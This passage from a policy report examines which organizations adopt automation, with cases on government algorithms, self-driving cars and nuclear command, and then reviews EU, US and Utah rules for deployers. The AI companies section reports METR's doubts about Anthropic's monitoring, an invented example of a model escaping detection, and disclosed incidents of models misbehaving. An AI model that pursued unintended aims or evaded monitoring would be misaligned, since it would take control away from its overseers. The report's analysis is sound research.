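Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. Agencies cancelled the other 43 systems, 12 during development or after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use. Legal challenges or government reviews contributed to 18 of those 31 cancellations, which suggests that many agencies didn't discover problems, or didn't act on them, until someone outside the agency intervened.

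But the search method favours that result, because newspapers report lawsuits over live systems far more often than decisions to abandon prototypes. The list probably leaves out many cases in which a capable agency tested a system, disliked the results and dropped it without announcing it.

### Why failures can't show who adopts

Suppose that 100 organizations adopt a system. Of these, 76 are able and fail 2 percent of the time, while 24 are less able and fail 20 percent of the time. On average, the able organizations produce 1.5 failures and the less able ones 4.8. The less able organizations therefore account for about three quarters of the failures, although they are only about a quarter of the adopters. Someone who investigated only the failures could easily conclude that automation attracts less able organizations.

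Very different groups of adopters can produce the same result, as these invented figures show.

| Adopters that are less able | Their failure rate | Failure rate of able adopters | Failures that come from the less able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 20% | 2% | 76% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 2% | 76% |
| 76% | 2% | 2% | 76% |

Inquiries into failures provide only the figures in the last column. To work out which row is true, researchers also need to know how often each group fails, which requires counting the adoptions that went well. Even the first column is not enough to show adverse selection, because that also depends on who didn't adopt. If 76 percent of adopters are able, they are better than average when 60 percent of all organizations are able, but worse than average when 90 percent are.

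Investigators can also examine only the failures they learn about, and an organization that doesn't monitor its system may never notice that the system is failing. Suppose that in the first row all the failures at able organizations become public, but only a quarter of those at less able ones do. Investigators would then see 1.5 failures from able organizations for every 1.2 from less able ones, and might conclude that ability offers little protection. The bias could run the other way if skilled agencies fix their mistakes before journalists hear of them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

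### Audits of systems in ordinary use

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by examining systems that have not caused a scandal. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, privacy, data quality and security, and six failed at least one. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely to occur. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

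If two thirds of ordinary systems have weak controls, as these results suggest, an inquiry that finds weak controls at a failed agency has not shown much about what set it apart. Even if every failed system had weak controls, they would be only 1.5 times as common among failed systems as among systems in general. However, the two-thirds estimate is unreliable, because it comes from only nine systems and the auditors did not choose them at random.

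In the court's broader follow-up survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), 70 organizations reported 433 AI systems, including experiments and systems no longer in use. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only about 5 percent appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organizations did not know whether about a third of the systems in use were performing as expected. Many of these systems do routine work, such as transcribing speech or searching documents, so a missing risk assessment is not always dangerous.

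Large, technically skilled agencies also have gaps in how they govern AI. The Australian Taxation Office builds its own models and had 43 of them in use in May 2024. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found that the tax office had not completed its own required data ethics assessments for 74 percent of them. The tax office had the staff to do this work, which suggests that having the necessary skills does not ensure that an agency uses them.

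British evidence gives some support to advantageous selection. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, 37 percent had deployed AI and 70 percent described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting it. If that barrier is real, bodies with fewer skills should tend to adopt later. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also warned that old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital staff could hold AI back. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. However, the survey recorded officials' opinions, and a skills shortage may do little to delay a body that buys a finished product from a vendor.

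None of these auditors compared the ability of adopters with that of non-adopters. But their work shows that weak oversight is common among public bodies that use AI, including capable ones, and that most systems with weak oversight have not produced a known disaster. Some of these systems may be harmless, while others may be making mistakes that nobody has looked for.

### Agencies that stopped in time

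Some agencies have shown competence by deciding not to go ahead with a system. Redden and colleagues describe how the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a system for predicting burglaries, and used their findings when it decided to drop the system.

Amsterdam went further in trying to make a risky system safe. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), which MIT Technology Review produced with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city designed it with the Dutch benefits scandal in mind. The model used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch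 citizens. Staff reweighted the cases in the training data, and the difference shrank.

The city then ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the right ones, and the city ended the project. Amsterdam had compared the system with its existing process on its own cases and accepted the result, which Australia's Department of Human Services did not do with Robodebt. A study that counted cancelled systems would group the two together despite this difference.

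Amsterdam's experience also shows that ability is not always enough. The city had money, data scientists, outside advisers and a strong wish to be fair, but still could not produce a model worth using. A less able city might have launched the first version, or bought a similar model and never found the bias. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, partly because it doubted there was enough fraud to justify it.

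Britain's Department for Work and Pensions dropped at least six AI prototypes, according to documents The Guardian obtained in January 2025. One, called A-cubed, was meant to help staff guide jobseekers into work, and another, Aigent, was meant to speed up disability payments. Officials wrote that it was hard to test such systems thoroughly, make them reliable and get them to work on a large scale. The documents don't show whether the department dropped the prototypes to protect claimants or because it had concluded they weren't worth the money.

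The same department used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. It kept using the model after its own analysis found statistically significant differences in how the model treated different groups, arguing that the model was still reasonable and proportionate because a person makes the final decision. An agency that drops a prototype loses the money it has spent, but switching off a live system may also mean admitting past mistakes and giving up savings already in the budget, as it did with Robodebt.

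## Rivalry in self-driving cars, AI companies and nuclear forces

Fear of a rival is another reason to automate early. A benefit agency has no competitors, but a driverless taxi company may lose its market to a competitor that launches first, and a government may fear that an enemy's missiles will arrive before it can respond. This pressure could favour organizations skilled enough to automate quickly without taking risks, but it could also favour careless ones that are quick because they take risks.

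### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

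A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone else is, the leader has a capability of 1, the runner-up has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would get 0.25 by letting it win. But it could get almost 0.3 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3 and winning. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up gets about 0.2 whether it wins or loses and has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is

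*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. Once Δ is as large as *e*, the winner can afford full safety.

The most capable team also wins in the paper's other two versions. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety, so the most capable team has the highest score. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety and still win. For example, with two teams and enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.4. The first team wins with a score of 0.3 to the other's 0.2.

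In this model, rivalry therefore makes the ablest team less careful but never lets a less able team overtake it. That result depends on the assumption that all teams have the same enmity. A footnote in the paper mentions that enmity could differ between teams. A team could also care less about disaster. A less able team wins whenever its safety level is further below the abler team's than its capability is. If the team with a capability of 0.6 ignored the danger and chose a safety level of 0.1, it would score 0.5 and beat the abler team, with a 90 percent chance of disaster.

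How often that happens depends on how much skill matters. In a race between a team that takes every precaution and one that takes none, the reckless team always wins if capabilities range from 0 to 1. It wins about 68 percent of the time if they range from 0 to 5, and about 60 percent if they range from 0 to 10.

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, there is no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, but the risk is 42 percent when everyone knows every team's capability. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

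The winner can also become safer without any company becoming more skilled. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every company to give away part of any extremely large profits. If every company pledged half of those profits to causes it valued as much as its own success, losing would matter half as much to each of them. In the first example, this would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8.

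The model assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally. In a race between taxi companies, most of the physical harm falls on passengers and other people on the road, so a company may have even less reason to be careful.

### Uber and Cruise

Self-driving car companies use broadly similar technology but have introduced it at very different speeds. They usually build the system they deploy, so they have far more technical skill than an agency that buys its system from a vendor.

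Uber set up its self-driving division in 2015, six years after Google began the project that became Waymo. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking if it could no longer prevent a crash. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator, who was supposed to take over when necessary, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

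The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also blames Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, even though they had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

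Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber could have foreseen the situation. Six months after the crash, its engineers had software that, in the company's own simulation, would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber seems to have had the skill to fix the problem but no process that made anyone do so in time.

Uber also had earlier warnings. Its test cars in Tempe had been involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Arizona officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies.

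Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was one of the leaders in self-driving cars. Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022) quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, telling investors that the company would not constrain commercialization "because we have the lead right now". In the race model, a bigger lead allows a team to be more careful, but Barra treated it as a reason to expand. Cruise started services in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and internally aimed to reach ten cities by the end of 2023, according to ABC7 News' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*.

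In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published. Staff tried to play a video of the dragging at those briefings, but connection problems interfered at three of them, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

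The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later faced a more serious charge. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving the road safety regulator a written report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. California had already suspended its driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

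Cruise's crash, which another driver started, shows that the company was poor at telling regulators about its errors, but a single crash can't show whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Like Uber, Cruise created a senior safety job only after a crash. Company insiders blamed the chief executive's wish to dominate Waymo and a culture that put speed before safety, according to a press report quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Another look at Cruise*. But they were speaking after the failure, when speed was the obvious thing to blame.

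### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, moved first and has the best safety record for which there is good evidence. By January 2020, its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person at the wheel. That October, it opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271 million miles with no driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures also imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

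Waymo calculated these figures itself, and some of its choices affect the result. The human injury rate includes an adjustment for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least the driver, so the comparison somewhat favors Waymo. But the empty miles can't explain why Waymo's cars injured 93 percent fewer pedestrians.

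An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix. It kept an employee in each car at first, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) describes the move to full autonomy there as "slow going". Tesla expanded to other cities faster. It had opened the service in six cities by the end of July 2026, and in November Fort Worth became the seventh to offer rides without a safety monitor, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised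 cars had driven only 380,000 miles by late July and just over a million by early September.

These distances are too short to show much about serious crashes. The table applies the human crash rates in Waymo's data to each distance. The last column gives the chance that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had no crash with a serious injury.

| Distance | Expected injury crashes | Expected serious-injury crashes | Chance of no serious-injury crash |
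|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 miles (Tesla, late July 2026) | 1.4 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 million miles (Tesla, early September 2026) | 3.8 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 10 million miles | 38 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 271 million miles (Waymo, June 2026) | 1,020 | 58 | Almost 0% |

A perfect record over a million miles would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's cars cause fewer serious injuries than people do. To be 95 percent confident of that, the company would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Tesla announced in December that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles but didn't make clear whether that included miles with a supervisor, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

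Crash counts without mileage are no better as evidence against the company. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. A petition makes the more specific allegation that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones. The federal road safety regulator began to evaluate it in October, but its file (NHTSA, 2026) lists no crashes or injuries and contains no conclusion.

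Waymo was more eager than Tesla by date of adoption, since it removed the human from its cars first. But Tesla had less public evidence of safety when it took that step, so by that measure it was the more eager company. Tesla may have better evidence than it has published, because its customers supervise related software over a very large number of miles. Those miles don't show what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, however.

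Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and two of them were included because they failed, but they suggest that regulators shouldn't treat an early start as a sign of recklessness. Neither trailing nor leading the race made a company careful. Uber started behind and removed a safeguard to run more cars, and Cruise expanded fast from a leading position.

### AI companies

AI companies are among the most eager to automate their own work, and they have rare technical skill. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports this figure from the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. Few organizations are better placed than Anthropic to understand the system they rely on.

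Although most programming isn't a critical decision, some of this code may train, monitor or secure AI systems that other people depend on, and mistakes in it could do serious harm. The amount of code also makes review harder. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who went from 100 lines a day to 4,500 would have about six seconds to read each line in an eight-hour day. AI can do some of the checking, but then someone has to test how well it checks.

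*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examines how well Anthropic understands the danger from its own systems. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version of the review also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

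Safety that depends on a model's limits won't last if the model keeps improving. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, is inclined to, and escapes detection. If the probabilities of these three conditions are 1, 10 and 50 percent, the overall risk is 0.05 percent. If the next model has a 90 percent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4.5 percent. A company could have an excellent record with the first model and still be unable to use the second one safely.

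In 2026, both companies disclosed incidents in which their models had misbehaved, some of which affected outside organizations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Skill was not enough to prevent every failure. But the incidents don't show that less skilled companies would have done as well, since they might have had more failures and noticed fewer of them.

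Competition may keep companies from using all their skill. In the race model, the winner is least careful when its closest rival is almost as capable. Fear of disaster still makes it hold back a little, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race without that restraint. If a company expects its rival to go ahead, and a catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, holding back offers little protection, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy.

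That reasoning treats the rival's behavior as fixed. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI as capable as people in most kinds of work makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. If so, a company or country that slowed down would lose less than it does in the simple model.

### Nuclear forces and the Perimeter system

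Governments with nuclear weapons want to deter an attack by being able to retaliate even if the enemy strikes first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries are more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear losing that ability. A country with missile submarines that an enemy can't find has time to check a warning. A country whose leaders and missiles might not survive the first few minutes of an attack has more reason to let a machine respond.

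Suppose that a secure country has a 95 percent chance of being able to retaliate and an insecure one has a 40 percent chance. If an automated system raised both to 99 percent, the secure country would gain 4 percentage points and the insecure one 59. If the system also carried the same small risk of an accidental launch in both countries, only the insecure one might think the risk worth taking. Weakness creates the motive, as it does for organizations that automate because they fall short of a target. But here the weakness is military, and a militarily weak country isn't necessarily bad at building or supervising software.

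No country can properly test an AI system for nuclear early warning on real cases. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI might make early warning more accurate because it can process huge amounts of data quickly, but warning systems raised false alarms during the Cold War, and there is little real data on nuclear war from which to train a better one. Even a system that gave a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 would do so about once every 27 years. If no attack ever came, all of its alarms would be false. Organizations with technical skill can reduce that problem, but they would still have little real data to train on.

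The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the closest thing to a test of the argument. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, radiation and ground tremors of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, the decision passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

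Perimeter entered service in 1985, when Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles could kill them before they could give an order. That fits Horowitz and colleagues' argument well. However, the Soviet Union considered but rejected a fully automatic version, and kept people in the final decision. Some people who worked on Perimeter also said it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who received an unclear warning could wait, knowing that retaliation was possible even if they died.

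The United States responded to the same fear by keeping a general airborne at all times from 1961 to 1990, in an aircraft whose crew could take command of the nuclear forces. It also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but no known system that passed authority to a bunker crew based on sensor readings. This comparison supports the idea that a country with other ways to protect its command has less need to automate. But it covers only two countries, and most of what is known about Perimeter comes from former insiders.

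A secure country can also come to feel insecure. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI to preserve its deterrent. In 2022, the American government instead committed, with Britain and France, to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision itself.

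Three of these four countries have long relied on submarines that are hard to find, so they had little reason to want the option they gave up. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea did not join either statement. Neither statement provides for inspections, and the one by Biden and Xi would permit a system like Perimeter, in which people make the final decision but depend on machines for almost everything they know about the attack.

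## What regulation should ask of organizations that deploy AI

Automation causes harm for different reasons, and each calls for a different rule. A rule that tested agencies' technical skill would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because Australian officials ignored legal warnings they already had. A fine alone would not have taught anyone in Arkansas how the home-care formula worked.

| Why automation does harm | Rule that fits | Why other rules fall short |
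|---|---|---|
| The system is unsafe whoever uses it | Regulate the product before vendors can sell it | Checking every buyer repeats the same work |
| The system is safe only in capable hands | Test the deployer | Approval of the product doesn't cover the staff who run it |
| The harm falls on other people | Make the deployer pay for more of it | Training doesn't change what the deployer gains |
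| Money pressure drives adoption | Change the funding rule | Tests and fines have to work against a reward that stays in place |

Regulating the product takes the least effort where it works, because one test protects every later user. It suits faults that come with the software, such as the missing diabetes calculation in the program that Arkansas and New York both installed. It suits Epic's sepsis model less well, because that model's usefulness depended on each hospital's patients and tuning. In food aid, Congress could count wrongful denials in the error rate that determines what states pay, which would weaken the incentive to close suspicious cases without checking them.

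Regulators often can't tell whether an agency is unable to test its system or would rather not know the result. Offering free help with testing might help them find out, since an agency that lacks skill has a reason to accept. A refusal would suggest that the agency benefits from not knowing, although it might just be overworked.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act mainly regulates the product. It places most duties on the *provider*, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit, policing and public benefits, must test and document them before sale. Providers assess most of these systems themselves.

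The Act also gives deployers duties in *Article 26*, reprinted on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights, they must stop using it and tell the authorities.

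These duties cover much of what an organization needs to be able to do to use AI safely, but nobody checks before launch that a deployer can carry them out. Deployers also don't have to test the system on their own past cases. The closest requirement is that any input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies asked to document competent oversight tend to point to an organizational chart. A chart shows who is responsible for a system, but not whether that person could recognize a wrong result.

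Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs. They then send a completed template to the authority, which doesn't have to approve it.

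This is mostly paperwork, though it could help. If an official in Arkansas had been required to list the groups at risk, they might have thought to count how many people would lose hours. But an agency can describe a good oversight plan without employing anyone able to follow it.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock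 and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem.

The new timetable also favors organizations that deploy early, because a system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer that introduces hiring software in November 2027 would escape the duties, while one that spent two more months testing a newly released product would have to comply. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the exemption covers a whole type and model. The second employer might therefore also escape the duties by choosing a product that was already on sale. Public authorities get a delay instead of a permanent exemption, and must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2, 2030.

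The amendment also weakened a broader duty that covers staff who work with any AI system, not only high-risk ones. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. One of the amendment's stated reasons is the burden on smaller companies, some of which probably need the training most.

### American federal rules

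The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* quotes the definition: AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety. Such decisions are close to what this report calls critical decisions.

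Under OMB's minimum practices, agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for harm, train the people who run them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes this memorandum and its predecessor as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures for agencies.

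These rules address deployers' capacity more directly than the European ones because they require testing and training before use. But each agency judges its own work and can grant itself a waiver, although some limit this. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department and NASA, had met the requirements, while a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified some of their systems so that the rules no longer covered those systems. Reclassifying may be correct, but it can also be an easy way to avoid the rules. An agency can say that a tool only makes recommendations, even if its staff almost always follow them.

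Some agencies seem to have struggled with capacity. In an earlier FedScoop report, the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., described funding and staffing pressures that affected more than its AI work.

The memorandum doesn't cover the state agencies that run Medicaid and food aid, where several of the failures described earlier occurred. Guidance from USDA (2024) partly filled this gap by telling states to determine which uses of AI in nutrition programs required federal notice or approval under existing rules. It treated a tool that recommends an eligibility decision as seriously as one that makes the decision. However, the guidance carried out a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

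### A state law that examines the applicant

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) comes closer to testing the deployer. It lets a state office temporarily exempt a company from certain rules so the company can try out an AI system. The applicant must show that it has the technical expertise to test the system responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations, and an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks. The trial must also be limited in scale.

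The office therefore assesses the organization's capacity before the trial starts, rather than letting the organization assess itself. But the test applies only to companies that want an exemption, so an organization whose system breaks no existing rule never has to take it, however little it knows about AI.

| Rule | Examines the system | Examines the deployer's capacity | Who judges before use |
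|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on providers | Yes | No | Usually the provider |
| EU Article 26 | Through monitoring during use | Requires competent overseers, without a prior check | The deployer |
| EU Article 27 | On paper | On paper | The deployer |
| M-25-21 | Yes, by testing | Partly, through staff training | The agency itself |
| Utah's exemption | Yes, in a limited trial | Yes | A state office |

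### Testing an institution's readiness

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a general test for the institution that receives a system. They ask whether a particular institution is ready to use a particular system on a particular scale, because a school system might be ready for a translation tool but not for software that screens children for learning problems. Their questions cover five areas:

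- **Operations:** Does someone have the authority to approve or stop the project, and does it fit the way staff work?
- **Data:** Can the institution collect data that represent the people the system will assess?
- **Human oversight:** Are there enough qualified reviewers, and can they overrule the system?
- **Money:** Who will pay for maintenance after the pilot?
- **Law:** Is there a legal basis for using the data, and can people challenge a result?

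The answers lead to one of four verdicts: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader use. Some gaps, such as having no legal right to share the data, block a project. Others only limit it, so an institution that has trained too few staff might still run a small pilot.

The three authors work at an AI research center in the Philippine Department of Education. They developed the questions from two projects in a large national school system that they don't name. One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs to find children who may need medical attention. The team built early models within two months, then needed more than six months to arrange data collection at additional schools. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. Its developers held it back because their data covered too narrow a range of children,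 and because wider use depended on having somewhere to refer the children it identified.

The other project analyzes recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, and safeguards against labels that might stigmatize a child.

In both projects, officials asked sensible questions before harm occurred, but this can't show that the framework predicts harm. Testing that would require scoring many institutions before launch and comparing the scores with their later error rates. Legara and colleagues say that independent teams need to try the framework in other countries and sectors before anyone recommends it for general use. They also set no pass marks, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same institution.

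A regulator could add a practical exercise to the questions. It might give an agency's reviewers 200 past cases, insert a clear error into the system's output in 20 of them, and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also ask them to explain a few results to a claimant and to switch the system off for a day. The Arkansas officials who testified that they didn't understand the formula would have failed the explanation task. An exercise like this is harder to fake than a questionnaire, although staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

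### Permission by stages

Regulators can allow a little automation at first and more as results come in. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

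A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they take effect. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. In the terms used earlier, the system decides with review at first and later decides alone.

Suppose that neither stage turns up a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

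*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that a system with a 1% error rate would do this well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

A clean first stage is therefore weak evidence. If the true rate were 3 percent, the next 400 prescriptions would include about 12 serious errors, and the physician would see them only afterwards. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose. The size of a program also matters. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies, so even a 0.6 percent rate of serious errors would have meant about 5,200 wrong results.

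The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every serious error. If physicians caught only 80 percent of them, an error rate of up to 3.7 percent would still be plausible after 100 clean cases. Results for all patients can also hide a problem in a small group. If 5 percent of patients have a particular allergy, only about 25 of the first 500 will have it. Even if no errors are found among those 25, an error rate of up to 11 percent is still plausible for patients with that allergy.

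A clean record is weaker evidence of safety once the vendor changes the software or the deployer uses it for different patients. Weekly samples can catch the effects of such changes, but slowly. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update raises the serious error rate from almost zero to 1 percent. Each week's sample has an 18 percent chance of including an error. On average, the physician would find the first one after five or six weeks, by which time about 11 patients would have received a harmful prescription. A regulator could reduce this delay by requiring a return to full review after every major update.

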